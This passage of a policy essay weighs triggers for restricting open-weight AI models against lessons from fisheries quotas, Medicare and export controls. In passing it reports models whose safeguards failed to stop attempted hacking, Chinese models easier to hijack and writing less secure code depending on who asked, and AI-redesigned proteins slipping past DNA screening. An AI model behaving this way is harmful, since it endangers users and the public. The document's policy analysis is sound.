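Officials can also limit the harm from false early alarms by putting a soft trigger before the hard one. Lawrence and colleagues advise setting the two at different levels so that they don't fire at the same time. In the example with scores, a closed model that reached 48 could prompt officials to prepare a restriction. If the alarm proved false, they would have wasted some work, but no developer would have had to hold back a model.

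## How do governments escape their own triggers?

Officials can escape a trigger by ignoring the result, postponing its effect, redefining the measure, cutting funding for the rule or repealing it. European fisheries ministers long used the simplest method, setting catch limits higher than scientists advised.

### Quotas above the advice

Each year ICES recommends a maximum catch for each stock, and EU ministers set the legal quotas in about three days of private talks. *Landing the blame* (Carpenter, Kleinjans and colleagues, 2016) compared about 1,500 quotas from 2001 to 2015 with the advice and found that about seven in ten were higher. The total excess averaged 471,490 tonnes a year, or 20 percent above the advice. The paper counts quotas below the advice as equal to it, so they do not reduce this figure.

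Ministers exceeded the advice most where the advised cuts were deepest. Following the advice would have reduced Spain's and Portugal's quotas by almost a quarter in an average year, and their quotas exceeded the advised level by 37 percent, more than any other country's. This pattern is partly circular. The paper measures each advised cut from the previous year's quota, so an inflated quota makes the next advised cut look bigger. But the problem also grows this way in practice, because a minister who avoids a cut this year faces a larger one next year. John Gummer, a former British fisheries minister, said the arguments were "not about conservation, unless of course you are arguing about another country".

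The excess fell from 33 percent in 2001 to 7 percent in 2015, although ministers still exceeded the advice about as often. They have since done so less often. FishSec (2025), an environmental group, cites a count in which the share of quotas above the advice fell from 71 percent in 2016 to about a quarter in 2024. Sharing a stock makes restraint harder. ClientEarth's *Taking stock 2024* (2024) found that, for fully assessed stocks, 94 percent of the quotas the EU sets alone followed the advice, compared with 73 percent of those it shares with the UK.

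Fishing pressure fell as well. According to the European Commission's *Sustainable fishing in the EU* (2026), fleets overfished 67.5 percent of the assessed north-east Atlantic stocks in 2003 and 31 percent in 2024, up from 20 percent in 2023. A 2013 reform required sustainable fishing rates by 2020. The EU missed that deadline, but having one may have moved ministers closer to the advice.

### Mackerel and the convenient scenario

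In September 2025 ICES estimated that north-east Atlantic mackerel had fallen below its biomass limit. ICES's *Mackerel (Scomber scombrus) in subareas 1-8 and 14 and in divisions 9.a* (2025) advised catching no more than 174,357 tonnes in 2026, 77 percent less than the expected catch for 2025. That December the UK, Norway, Iceland and the Faroe Islands agreed on 299,010 tonnes (Scottish Government, *Management of shared fish stocks*, 2025), 71 percent above the advice.

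It came from ICES's own list of scenarios. When a stock is below its trigger biomass, the usual formula lowers the fishing rate in proportion:

0.191 × 2.74 ÷ 4.12 ≈ 0.127

The estimated spawning stock was 2.74 million tonnes, below the trigger of 4.12 million, so the target fishing rate of 0.191 was cut proportionally to 0.127, which gives a catch of 299,010 tonnes. The stock was also below the limit of 3.07 million tonnes, so ICES cut the catch further, to a level that would give the mackerel an even chance of being back above the limit in 2027. The four governments kept the proportional cut and dropped the extra one.

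| Catch in 2026 (tonnes) | What it represents | Chance that the stock is below the limit in 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No fishing | 39% |
| 174,357 | ICES's advice | 50% |
| 299,010 | The four governments' quota | 57% |
| 435,390 | The full target rate | 65% |
| 755,143 | The same catch as expected for 2025 | 79% |

The governments could then present an override as compliance. World Fishing reported that they called their figure an "MSY catch scenario", where MSY stands for maximum sustainable yield. In WeAreAquaculture's *Norway, UK, Iceland and Faroe Islands agree to a 48% reduction*, the Faroese government says the quota follows an ICES principle. Both descriptions are partly true, which makes this kind of escape harder to criticize than an open refusal to comply.

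The quota was still 60 percent below the expected 2025 catch, so the advice had some effect even on governments that rejected it. The estimated extra risk from the higher quota was also modest. But the deal left out other countries that fish for mackerel, including the EU's members. NewsIreland.EU's *Scientists advise cutting mackerel catch* (2026) reports that the 2026 catch will probably reach about 400,000 tonnes. In the ICES table, a catch of that size corresponds to roughly a 63 percent chance of the stock being below the limit. Countries have set their mackerel quotas without a common agreement since 2010, and total catches have exceeded the advice by an average of 39 percent.

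The European Commission's *North-East Atlantic fisheries sway over serious disagreements on sustainable fishing* (2025) reports that the EU had proposed a quota in line with the advice, but most members of the regional fisheries commission opposed it. The EU followed the advice anyway. Its fishing industry complained, in Europêche's *Four-party mackerel agreement sidelines EU, rewards overfishing and creates unlevel playing field*, that competitors were profiting from the EU's restraint. AI companies with clauses about less careful rivals share this worry.

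In October 2026 ICES doubled its recommended catch, to 352,938 tonnes for 2027. It now estimated the spawning stock at 3.2 million tonnes. Ian Gatt, who chairs a Scottish industry group, said in *Industry welcomes mackerel stock increase* (Strong, 2026) that the improvement vindicated the four governments. That does not follow, because ICES had forecast a 2026 stock of 2.73 million tonnes under the governments' quota and 2.78 million with no fishing. No quota could have produced 3.2 million, so the higher estimate must come mainly from new information about the fish. The original advice may well have been too strict, but the governments had no way of knowing that when they rejected it.

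### A longer season for red snapper

The US Commerce Department faced a harder problem with red snapper in the Gulf of Mexico. The stock was recovering under a plan meant to rebuild it by 2032. Anglers caught their share faster as the fish became more plentiful, so federal managers kept shortening the season. The five Gulf states responded with longer seasons in their own waters, which used up more of that share. In 2017 private anglers had a three-day season in federal waters.

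That June the department added 39 days. In a Federal Register notice, *Fisheries of the Caribbean, Gulf of Mexico, and South Atlantic* (2017), it openly acknowledged that private anglers would "substantially exceed" their catch limit and that rebuilding the stock could take up to six years longer. In return, all five states agreed to a common summer season, and Florida and Alabama gave up their fall seasons. The department expected the stock to keep growing, though more slowly, and called this "a risk worth taking".

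These reasons were serious. State and federal rules had been working against each other, and a catch limit that states can use up on their own is a poor control. But the department allowed no public comment before the change, saying that vacationing anglers needed as much notice as possible. US Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce Announces Changes to the 2017 Gulf of Mexico* (2017) credits members of Congress, especially the House majority whip, with helping to make the deal. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Overfishing of Gulf Red Snapper Likely After Feds Extend Season* (2017) forecast that the year's landings by all fishermen would exceed the legal limit by at least 37 percent. Two conservation groups sued in July, but the season ran to its end.

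### Two Medicare triggers

Medicare, the US health insurance program for older people, has had one trigger that cut spending automatically and another that only called for a proposal.

In 1997, Congress created the sustainable growth rate, an automatic trigger for cutting Medicare's fees to doctors. The formula compared total spending on doctors' services with a target that grew roughly in line with the economy. If spending exceeded the target, fees fell the next year unless Congress passed a law to stop the cut. The formula cut fees by about 5 percent in 2002. From 2003 on, Congress postponed every further cut, in 17 laws. Many of these laws required Medicare to calculate later fees as if the postponement had never happened, so the postponed cuts accumulated. By early 2015, doctors faced a cut of about 21 percent.

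Congress repealed the formula that April, by 392 votes to 37 in the House and 92 to 8 in the Senate. Members argued that the cut would drive doctors away from Medicare patients. They also argued that the formula gave no individual doctor a reason to economize, because it punished all doctors for their combined spending. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that the repeal law would add $141 billion to deficits over about a decade.

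The other trigger, the Medicare funding warning, dates from 2003. Medicare's trustees issue it when two annual reports in a row project that general tax revenue will soon cover more than 45 percent of the program's costs. The president must then send Congress a bill to fix the problem, and the law gives that bill a fast track. The first warning came in 2007. President Bush sent a bill in February 2008, and in July the House voted to switch off the fast track. The Obama administration sent no bills in response to later warnings, and no warning up to 2025 led to a law.

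The automatic trigger achieved more than the funding warning, even though Congress almost never let it take effect. Congress could ignore the warning without consequence, but each postponement of the automatic cut needed a majority, a presidential signature and usually a way to pay for it. The Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget, a group that campaigns for lower deficits, found that Congress had covered nearly all of the cost with savings elsewhere, mostly in health care. Doctors' fees also rose very little in those years, because Congress usually replaced the cut with a freeze or a small increase.

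### Sage-grouse and the power of the purse

The greater sage-grouse is a ground-nesting bird of the American West. In 2015 the US Fish and Wildlife Service decided that the bird did not need protection under the Endangered Species Act, partly because federal agencies had just strengthened 98 land-use plans to protect its habitat. Many of the plans had soft and hard triggers.

Idaho's soft trigger started a review if the number of male birds counted at breeding grounds, or the amount of important habitat, fell 10 percent below its 2011 level. The hard trigger required a 20 percent fall in either one and, for the bird counts, a population that was clearly shrinking. It automatically extended the strictest land-use rules to the next-best habitat in the area, a much firmer response than the deer at Pinedale ever got.

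In 2019, the Trump administration amended the plans in seven states, saying it wanted to align them with the states' own plans and allow more flexibility. One change let the Bureau of Land Management reverse a trigger's response once the bureau decided that conditions no longer warranted it. It is sensible to have a way to end a restriction, but this one let the agency that wanted to issue drilling and grazing permits also decide when the birds had recovered. That October, a federal judge in Idaho suspended the amendments and restored the 2015 rules, finding that the bureau had probably failed to consider alternatives and study the effects properly. The Biden administration then spent most of its term on its own revision and finished it for only two states, Colorado and Oregon.

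A land-use plan is slow to change in either direction because each amendment needs an environmental study that opponents can challenge. Congress took a quicker route in December 2014, when it barred the Fish and Wildlife Service from spending money on a rule to list the bird as threatened or endangered. It has repeatedly renewed the ban. The ban left endangered species law unchanged but made listing, the strongest response behind the triggers, unavailable.

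Congress also used its control of funding against another Medicare trigger. The Affordable Care Act of 2010 created a board that would propose savings if Medicare's costs grew too fast, and its proposals would take effect unless Congress passed equivalent ones. Opponents objected that unelected officials would control health spending. Congress took back $10 million of the board's $15 million budget for 2012, and no president ever appointed a member. As a fallback, the law required the health secretary to make the proposals if the board did not. Congress repealed the whole arrangement in 2018, before costs had grown fast enough to trigger it.

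A cut to monitoring would be harder to notice. If an agency halves the number of samples in a survey, the sampling error rises by about 41 percent. The survey can then miss a modest decline, and officials can truthfully report that they found no statistically significant change.

### AI promises

An executive order is the easiest kind of rule to undo, because a new president needs only to sign a revocation. President Trump revoked the 2023 order that prompted NTIA's work on open-weight models on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. That order had also required developers to report their safety tests of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The White House said the order had burdened companies with unnecessary requirements and held back American innovation. It did not argue that the risks had fallen or that NTIA's indicators were poor. Within four months, the Commerce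 Department had also dropped the AI Diffusion Rule.

Some monitoring survived, since CAISI still tests Chinese open-weight models. But the presidential instruction to work out what the government should do about open weights was gone before NTIA's proposed thresholds had become more than a recommendation.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy shows what can happen to a company's promise. In the first version, from September 2023, Anthropic committed to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. It has since loosened the policy in several steps:

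- In October 2024 it lengthened the maximum time between full rounds of testing from three months to six, to avoid rushed work. It also disclosed that it had finished one earlier round three days late.
- In May 2025 it narrowed its security standard for more dangerous models, which no longer had to withstand sophisticated insiders. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied that standard. Anthropic recorded the change in the policy's public log.
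- In February 2026, in version 3.0, it gave up the unconditional promise to pause. It would now consider a delay if it was leading the field and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant.

Anthropic said it made the last change because tests were too ambiguous to show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, no company could meet the strictest security requirements alone, and governments had not followed with rules that applied to every company. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors were "blazing ahead". In exchange, the company promised regular public reports on risk and a published list of safety goals.

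All of these reasons are plausible, and Karnofsky had predicted in 2024 that voluntary promises would not hold once they became burdensome. But the tests' ambiguity could equally have justified more caution. Fishery scientists, for example, widen the safety buffer when they cannot tell whether a stock is above the limit. Anthropic also wrote the thresholds, ran most of the tests and decided when to change the rules, so outsiders could not tell whether a revision was honest or merely convenient.

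### Which remedies work?

**A restriction can take effect by default unless legislators vote to stop it.** The sustainable growth rate is the best evidence for this remedy and also shows how it fails. Under a default, the people who want an override have to gather the votes for it, and may have to pay for it. But once Congress had postponed one cut, postponing the next became routine, and the size of the pending cut became the main argument for another delay. Skipped restrictions should therefore not accumulate, and each one should be small enough that legislators could realistically let it take effect. A legislature can still repeal the law that contains the default.

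**Public reasons for every override.** The Commerce Department gave full reasons for the red snapper season and acknowledged that it would likely delay rebuilding the stock, but went ahead anyway. Publicity probably works better over many decisions than on any single one. Because the advised and agreed catch limits were both public, campaigners could show that EU ministers had exceeded the advice year after year, and the excess has since shrunk. The UK Government now publishes its own comparison, *Assessing the sustainability of fisheries catch limits negotiated by the UK*, which warns that quota areas rarely match the areas scientists assess, so the results can be interpreted in different ways. Even so, ClientEarth could cite the government's own reports to show that fewer than half of the quotas the UK negotiated for 2025 followed the advice.

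**An independent body should certify the measurement.** ICES estimates how many mackerel there are, and no minister can edit its estimate. This prevents officials from simply denying that they have crossed the threshold, but it did not stop four governments from choosing a different option from the same ICES table. A certifying body should therefore state one result under the agreed rule and label every other option as a departure from it. It also needs protected funding. A precautionary buffer like ICES's helps with that because fishing companies lose some of their catch if a smaller survey widens the buffer, which gives them a reason to oppose cuts to the survey.

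In 2006 Congress changed the main US fisheries law to require an annual catch limit for almost every federally managed fish stock, set to prevent overfishing. Regional councils, on which the fishing industry has many seats, propose the limits. The councils may propose less than their scientific committees recommend, but not more. If boats exceed a limit, corrective measures must follow. The limits took effect in 2010 for stocks already subject to overfishing and in 2011 for most others.

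NOAA Fisheries found overfishing in 41 stocks in 2007, or 17 percent of those whose status it knew. In 2023 it found overfishing in 21, about 6 percent. The cap probably explains part of the decline, because councils can no longer exceed scientific advice the way EU ministers did for years. But there is no uncapped American fleet for comparison, and overfishing also fell in Europe, where ministers may still exceed the advice. The law constrained the councils well, but it did not prevent the red snapper decision, because a cabinet secretary willing to break the limit for one summer could finish doing so before a court ruled.

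A number in a statute also needs someone other than the decision-makers to enforce it. The EU's plan for the Baltic Sea requires quotas that leave less than a 5 percent chance of a stock falling below its limit. *Fisheries Ministers Risk Breaking EU Law, Jeopardising Baltic Sea Recovery*, by the campaign group Coalition Clean Baltic, argues that ministers broke this rule when they raised the central Baltic herring quota by 15 percent from its 2025 level. The Brussels Times' *EU raises crucial Baltic fishing quotas but keeps cod limits strict* (2026) reports that ministers raised the same quota by 71 percent for 2027 but still kept it below the scientific advice.

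### The case for letting governments override

Scientists can estimate the chance that a fish stock will collapse, but they have no special authority to decide how many jobs to give up to reduce it. Voters can remove a minister who gets that wrong, but they cannot remove a formula, and the legislators who wrote it may have left office long ago. The revocation of Biden's executive order on AI fulfilled a promise in the 2024 Republican platform, which voters could read before the election.

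Rules also go wrong in ways their drafters did not foresee. By 2015 hardly anyone in Congress defended the Medicare formula, and enforcing it would have cut doctors' pay by a fifth for reasons unrelated to the quality or cost of their own work. The red snapper limit may have been too low. In 2021 a large congressionally funded survey estimated that the Gulf held roughly three times as many of the fish as federal scientists had assumed, which lent support to anglers who distrusted the official numbers. The allowable catch did not triple, because many of the fish live scattered over open seabed where anglers seldom go.

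The rule therefore has to allow good overrides, because a government that rules them out will probably lose the whole rule when the pressure builds. Other governments could copy the four mackerel governments, which asked ICES to simulate what would happen if they set quotas 10, 20 or 30 percent above its advice every year. Such a request makes the consequences of habitual overrides known before anyone commits to them, though it may look like an attempt to get permission for them. An override could also expire after a fixed time unless officials renew it with new evidence, and it should be signed by someone voters can hold responsible. A private company that rewrites its own policy cannot claim a democratic mandate for the change, however good its reasons.

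The democratic argument for letting governments override their triggers is weaker for publishing a model's weights than for a fishing quota, because later governments can't reverse a decision to let a developer publish a dangerous model. An override that allows publication should need more support than one that keeps a model closed for longer, such as a vote in the legislature instead of one official's signature.

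## What should a trigger set off, and would it work?

Overriding a trigger does little harm if the response would have failed anyway. A restriction on open-weight models could fail because it cannot recall published weights and may not bind a developer in another country. The table below lists the main responses from mildest to strictest, then two that do not restrict the weights. The timings are rough and assume that the government already has the legal power to act.

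| Response | Whom it binds | How fast it works | Does it help after release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closer monitoring | Government testers, and developers who must report | Days to weeks | Yes, as a warning to defenders |
| Mandatory testing before release | Domestic developers | About a month per model | Only by informing defenders |
| Delayed or staged release | Domestic developers | At once | No |
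| Access for vetted users only | Developers and the users they approve | Months, to set up the vetting | No |
| Duties on hosting platforms | Sites that distribute models, and companies that run them for customers | Days to remove a file, months to set up monitoring | Partly |
| Limits on use in government and critical infrastructure | Agencies, contractors and operators | Months for new purchases, years for installed systems | Yes, but only for those users |
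| Ban on publishing | Domestic developers | At once | No |
| Faster patching | Software makers and their customers | Days to months | Yes |
| Screening of DNA orders | Companies that make DNA | Months | Yes |

### From a test to a ban

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026, and uploaded the weights on July 27, a day ahead of schedule, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models*. British and American government testers published their joint assessment between those dates. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, cites their finding that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop attacks on software. The testers also rated the hacking abilities of recent Chinese models well behind those of the best American ones. Releasing the weights may therefore have been reasonable, but Moonshot would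 not have been obliged to wait even if the results had been worse.

A mandatory delay helps only if defenders use the time. If they fix nothing during two extra months, the same attacks happen two months later. An order to delay a release should therefore specify the work that has to happen before the delay ends.

Limiting a model to vetted users, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, gives defenders a head start, but this approach is safest when the weights stay on the developer's servers.

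Duties on hosting platforms would apply to two kinds of business. Sites such as Hugging Face distribute the files and could remove models that fail a test, along with copies whose safeguards someone has stripped out. Cloud companies run models for customers and could check customers' requests for signs of an attack. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) argues that firms providing access to models are often in the best position to detect and stop abuse. That seems right for the largest models, since running one at full capacity can take millions of dollars' worth of hardware, as Webster points out. Monitoring would not work for a small model on a laptop, and an attacker could rent computers in another country. It would also take away the privacy that leads many customers to choose open weights.

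The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the Republican chairs of two House committees recommended barring the use of Chinese open-weight models in federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. They also recommended building up American open models, and warned that removing the Chinese models later would take years.

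Some evidence supports that concern. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* cites independent tests in which Chinese models were far easier to hijack than American ones, and several Chinese models wrote less secure code depending on who was asking. Limits on use protect an agency from a flawed or compromised model but do not stop a criminal from using the same model against the agency.

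A ban on publishing is the only response that keeps a dangerous model out of everyone's hands, provided it comes in time. MacCarthy argues that mandatory reviews will be ineffective unless the government also bans the models that fail them.

### Defenses that work against any model

Faster patching leaves attackers less time to exploit a public fix, as GLM-5.3 did with Firefox. Suppose attackers need two days to build an attack from a fix and most users install the fix after 14 days, leaving them exposed for 12. If they installed it after five days, they would be exposed for three, so cutting installation time by about two-thirds would cut exposure by three-quarters. Some hospital and factory equipment can't be updated that quickly, and better models may shorten the attackers' two days to a few hours.

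One defense against biological weapons is to screen orders for custom-made DNA. The seller compares each order with sequences from dangerous organisms and checks who is buying. Sellers need to update their screening as AI improves. In 2025 Microsoft researchers reported that AI tools could redesign dangerous proteins so that screening software missed many of the DNA sequences encoding them, and that a software update caught most of these sequences.

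These defenses work equally well against closed models, foreign models and people who use no AI. They also don't restrict publication, so a false alarm does little damage. But they cover only some harms. Neither helps against fake sexual images, for example.

### What if the best open models come from abroad?

Most of the leading open-weight models are Chinese, so an American or European rule may restrain only the developers who are behind. MacCarthy quotes the reporter Tony Peng as saying that published weights spread around the world in minutes and that an American ban would stop only legitimate companies and researchers. This is a strong argument against banning the use of a model that is already public. A ban on publishing applies before a model spreads, so its value depends on how soon a foreign developer releases an equally dangerous one.

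The earlier threshold formula, F ÷ (F + eM), can show how much this matters. F and M are the costs of a false alarm and a miss, and e is the fraction of the harm that a restriction prevents. Suppose an equally dangerous foreign model appears L months later, and defenders need D months to make the ability much less useful to attackers. If the harm would be spread evenly over those D months, then

e = L ÷ D, as long as L is less than D.

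This example assumes that D is 12 months and that a miss is 50 times as bad as a false alarm. If the domestic model is four months ahead of its foreign rivals, e is one-third and the threshold is about 6 percent. With a one-month lead, the threshold rises to 19 percent. With no lead, the restriction prevents nothing, so it is never justified.

By Raschka's December figures, the best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 84 days behind China's Kimi K3.1 Pro. Withholding Ergo would have achieved nothing unless it has a dangerous skill that Kimi lacks.

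However, the best closed models are American. If OpenAI, Anthropic or Google published the weights of its strongest system, attackers everywhere would get a model several months ahead of anything Chinese developers have released. A national rule would be most useful in this case, which is plausible because OpenAI has published weights before and Meta planned to publish those of Muse Spark 1.2.

A rule that covered too many American models would push their users toward Chinese ones. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* says policies that impede American open-weight developers may be the greatest single threat to the country's lead in AI. That ranking is hard to test, but a customer who can't get an American model can download a Chinese one the same day. Hedlin wants the United States to treat safer open-weight models as a national priority. This would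 give customers an alternative, but attackers could still use the Chinese models.

A national rule might also spread to other countries. NTIA's *Geopolitical Considerations* warned that American restrictions could prompt other countries to restrict open-source systems, which would fragment the internet. People who worry more about misuse might welcome the spread of restrictions, because they would then apply to people outside the United States too.

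### Where export controls can reach

Khawam concludes that export controls can still reduce the risks of open-weight models, but only if they apply at the right chokepoints. For weights, controls must apply before publication. *The Open Weight Paradox*, a post on the forum LessWrong, explains that US export rules treat technology as "published" once it is available to the public without restrictions on passing it on. A developer could therefore escape the AI Diffusion Rule by publishing its weights, which is what a rule on open weights would try to prevent.

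Even for closed models, the government's power is uncertain. According to an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, it is legally unsettled whether a company has exported anything when a person abroad sends its model a prompt and gets a reply, which is the question behind the Commerce Department's June order to Anthropic. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) reports that an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order, arguing in part that it exceeded the department's legal authority.

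Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the day after that order and advertised it as a model without borders, according to Lawfare. The order did not cause the release, since the company had obviously trained the model long before, but it did give Z.ai a good selling point.

Controls on chips can affect foreign developers before they have trained a model. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in July 2026 that China makes too few chips to build stronger models than the United States unless it gets American chips. He also wanted a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, in which a company trains its model on a stronger model's answers. He thought distillation could bring Chinese developers within a few months of the American frontier.

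Just Security is more skeptical. It accepts that export controls may buy time, but not that they can decide who leads in AI when open releases and fine-tuning spread new methods around the world. Buying time would still help a trigger, because a longer gap between closed and open models gives officials more warning. But chip controls take months or years to affect what a foreign laboratory releases, so they are of little use against a model that is about to come out.

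The US government can also put a foreign developer on the Entity List, which restricts what other companies may sell to that developer. Uren (2026), in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, thought in July that the Trump administration was certain to list some Chinese technology companies. Listing a company would make it harder for that company to buy American technology, but would not by itself stop anyone from downloading its models.

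### Will China restrict its own open models?

The Chinese government could stop Chinese companies from publishing weights. Webster infers that officials did not see DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 as an unacceptable risk. Open releases also benefit China by winning users abroad, helping startups attract investors and staff, and undercutting expensive American models.

Webster doubts that fear of dissidents will change this policy, because the government already watches the domestic internet closely. A serious cyber threat to Chinese systems, or proof that a model could help someone make a new pathogen, seems more likely to change it. Even then, officials might decide that filtering the training data was enough. They may also expect American companies to encounter new dangers first, which would give officials time to block the next Chinese release. NTIA's "policymaking runway" depends on the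 same delay, and both plans weaken as it shrinks.

On October 16, 2026, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the controls would cover models deployed overseas containing restricted technology, but not access through websites and apps. Open-source exports would get simplified licensing, and anything already public would be exempt. *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), in the state-affiliated Global Times, reports that China would also ban exports of the core technology of large models trained on key sensitive national data.

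The headline of DIGITIMES's *China's proposed AI export controls target top-ranked foundation models, advanced agents* (2026) suggests that a model's ranking may affect whether it is controlled. If the final rules use rank as a threshold, the bar will move as new models come out, and a competitor's better release could free a model from control.

China required exporters to register some transfers starting the day it published the draft. According to a state-media account cited in *China won't stop its AI from going global, but it wants control* (2026), DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed the registration for releasing models openly and licensing them overseas by October 22. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on November 4. Open releases therefore continued after the draft, but registration may give officials a convenient point to refuse one.

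President Xi Jinping's promise in July to "encourage open source and openness" would not prevent that. The Strategist's *Some Chinese AI will go closed-source, but not all* argues that the phrase is vague enough for Beijing to rule out open models if necessary. The Jamestown Foundation sees a move toward tiered governance, which fits the draft's mix of bans, licenses and exemptions.

### What would an international agreement need?

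Amodei thinks safety testing must be global to work, so it must include China. He thinks limited cooperation against AI-assisted biological weapons is possible because it is in China's interest too. AsiaOne reports that in September 2026 the two governments set up a dialogue on advanced AI and a channel for communicating about incidents involving it.

An agreement on open weights would need much more, because the two countries would have to define the dangerous ability in the same way, trust each other's tests and agree on what happens to a model that fails. Each government could test its own developers' models on an agreed set of private tasks and share the results without handing over any weights. Biology is probably a better place to start than hacking, because both governments want hacking tools for their own use.

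Compliance would be easier to check than in most arms control, because publishing weights is a public act. But by the time inspectors noticed a violation, people would already have downloaded the weights. A government could also blame the release on a thief or a careless employee. The agreement would therefore need rules for securing the weights of models that had failed the test, and compliance with those rules would be much harder to verify.

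Other countries might object to an agreement between the two powers that control most of the best models. Researchers at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, described China's draft as a potential shift in its longtime support for open weights. Their October 2026 article, *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, has a subtitle about AI sovereignty, meaning a country's control over the AI it depends on. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* describes sovereignty as a once-niche concern that is now a widely shared priority.

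The June order to Anthropic, which cut off customers in every country, shows why. Downloadable Chinese models are only a partial answer. The Centre for Future Generations' *Towards European Open Digital Ecosystems* warns that Europe would replace one dependency with another if it adopted them uncritically. Countries that already have the weights could keep using them, but they would still depend on China for the next version. A deal that closed the most capable models would probably have to guarantee these countries some access in return.

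### Are model weights protected speech?

In the United States, a rule that required permission to publish weights might violate the First Amendment's protection of speech. Courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, which stop people from publishing something instead of punishing them afterward. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) considers it unclear whether weights are speech at all.

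The best-known precedent is a 1990s case about encryption. The mathematician Daniel Bernstein wanted to share an encryption program and a paper about it, but the State Department refused permission for both. Bernstein sued, and a federal district court ruled that both the paper and the program's source code were speech. An appeals panel agreed in 1999, but the full court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, and the government loosened its rules before the rehearing.

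Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor who described the case in Lawfare, distinguishes weights from source code because programmers write and read source code to communicate ideas, while weights act as instructions to a machine. One reply is that researchers study weights and learn from them, and that a developer may publish them for that purpose. Releases made for that purpose look more like speech than others do.

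Courts can also uphold a restriction on speech that targets what the material does. In 2001 a federal appeals court accepted that a program for breaking the copy protection on DVDs was speech, but still upheld an order against posting it because of what the program did. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* applies this reasoning to weights. It defends a bill that would restrict releases only if the developer could not certify that its model was reasonably safe from helping to cause mass casualties.

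In February 2026 another appeals court, in a case about files for 3D-printed guns, held that the First Amendment does not cover purely functional code with no expressive purpose, and that courts must look at the facts of each case. The decision helps the government, but it does not settle whether the First Amendment covers a model whose developer publishes it partly for research.

Vagle's advice is to build First Amendment protections into any licensing system, whatever the courts eventually decide about weights. The Supreme Court's 1965 decision in *Freedman v. Maryland*, about a state board that licensed films, shows what those protections might look like. Applied to weights, they would include:

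- a published standard that refers to what a model can do, and never to the opinions it expresses
- a short, fixed deadline for the government's decision
- a duty on the government to go to court if it wants to keep a model closed, and to prove its case there
- a quick ruling by the court
- freedom to publish papers about the model in the meantime.

These protections conflict with the safest default, which is to keep the weights closed if officials fail to decide. Under the *Freedman* approach, a publisher should be free to go ahead if the government does not act in time.

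The law could keep the weights closed until the developer files the required test results. The government would then have to clear the model or go to court before a deadline, and if it did neither, the developer could publish. An understaffed agency could miss the deadline and let a dangerous model through, so the law should specify in advance which test results oblige the government to go to court. The June letter to Anthropic would be a poor template because it was secret and came without warning.

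### What companies and think tanks want

More than 200 companies and other organizations, including Amazon, Google, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI, signed *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter that Microsoft published in July. They argue that open weights increase competition, give customers more control and let defenders use the same tools as attackers. They concede that the risks are "real and distinct" and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse, but they oppose a prohibition and ask policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions".

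The word "premature" implies that a restriction could be justified later, but the letter doesn't name the evidence that would justify it. The signatories support rigorous evaluation and protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". Their position is compatible with a trigger if a controlled test can demonstrate the harm. If "demonstrated" means that somebody has already used a model in an attack, the protection will come too late for that model.

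Amodei replied that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models. He agreed with much of the letter but not with its claim that broad access helps defenders. He feared that in biology a capable model might quickly help someone turn a virus into a weapon, while the defense would take years. He wanted mandatory testing for cyber, biological and alignment risks before the release of any sufficiently capable model, open or closed. Weaker models, such as those from startups and universities, would be exempt.

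Both sides have money at stake. Anthropic sells closed models, and many of the signatories sell chips or computing services to people who run open ones. But Google and OpenAI also sell closed models and signed anyway, so commercial interest does not explain every position.

AI companies have asked Congress for a safe harbor from antitrust law so that they can cooperate against security threats and the copying of their models. In October 2026, the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, proposed that in exchange they publish capable open-weight versions of their models on a predictable schedule, once each had passed an independent risk evaluation. The institute expects regular American releases to compete with Chinese ones, which now win customers largely on price.

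This would reverse the usual trigger, which restricts release after a bad test result, because a good result would lead to a release. It would also raise fewer free-speech problems, since companies could decline the offer. But developers that did not want the safe harbor, including some that already publish weights, would be likely to decline. The trade would also put pressure on evaluators to pass models that were due for release.

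These groups all accept some form of evaluation. They disagree mainly over whether it should be compulsory and what should happen to a model that fails. A testing requirement is therefore the part of a trigger that Congress could most plausibly pass first.

### Which responses should be automatic?

Some alarms will be false, so an automatic response should be easy to reverse. Two of the restrictions meet this requirement: mandatory testing and a short hold on publishing any model that fails. Testing could become mandatory for open-weight models as soon as a closed model showed a dangerous ability. If the alarm proved false, the developer would lose a few weeks of sales and could then release the same weights.

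The same result should also start defensive work. Officials could warn software makers and DNA companies before deciding what to do about the model. If a foreign developer published an equally dangerous model first, this work would matter more than the hold, and officials should have to reconsider the hold within days.

The other restrictions should come after a review. Vetted access requires someone to decide who qualifies. Monitoring by hosting companies would affect the privacy of every customer, most of whom have done nothing wrong. Removing a model from government systems may take years and should depend on flaws found in that model, not only on its country of origin. A lasting ban on publishing would do the most harm if it is wrong, and in the United States the government would probably have to defend it in court. A hold gives officials time to prepare that case, but it should end on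 a fixed date if they don't bring one.

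## What would a complete rule look like, and would it have fired in 2026?

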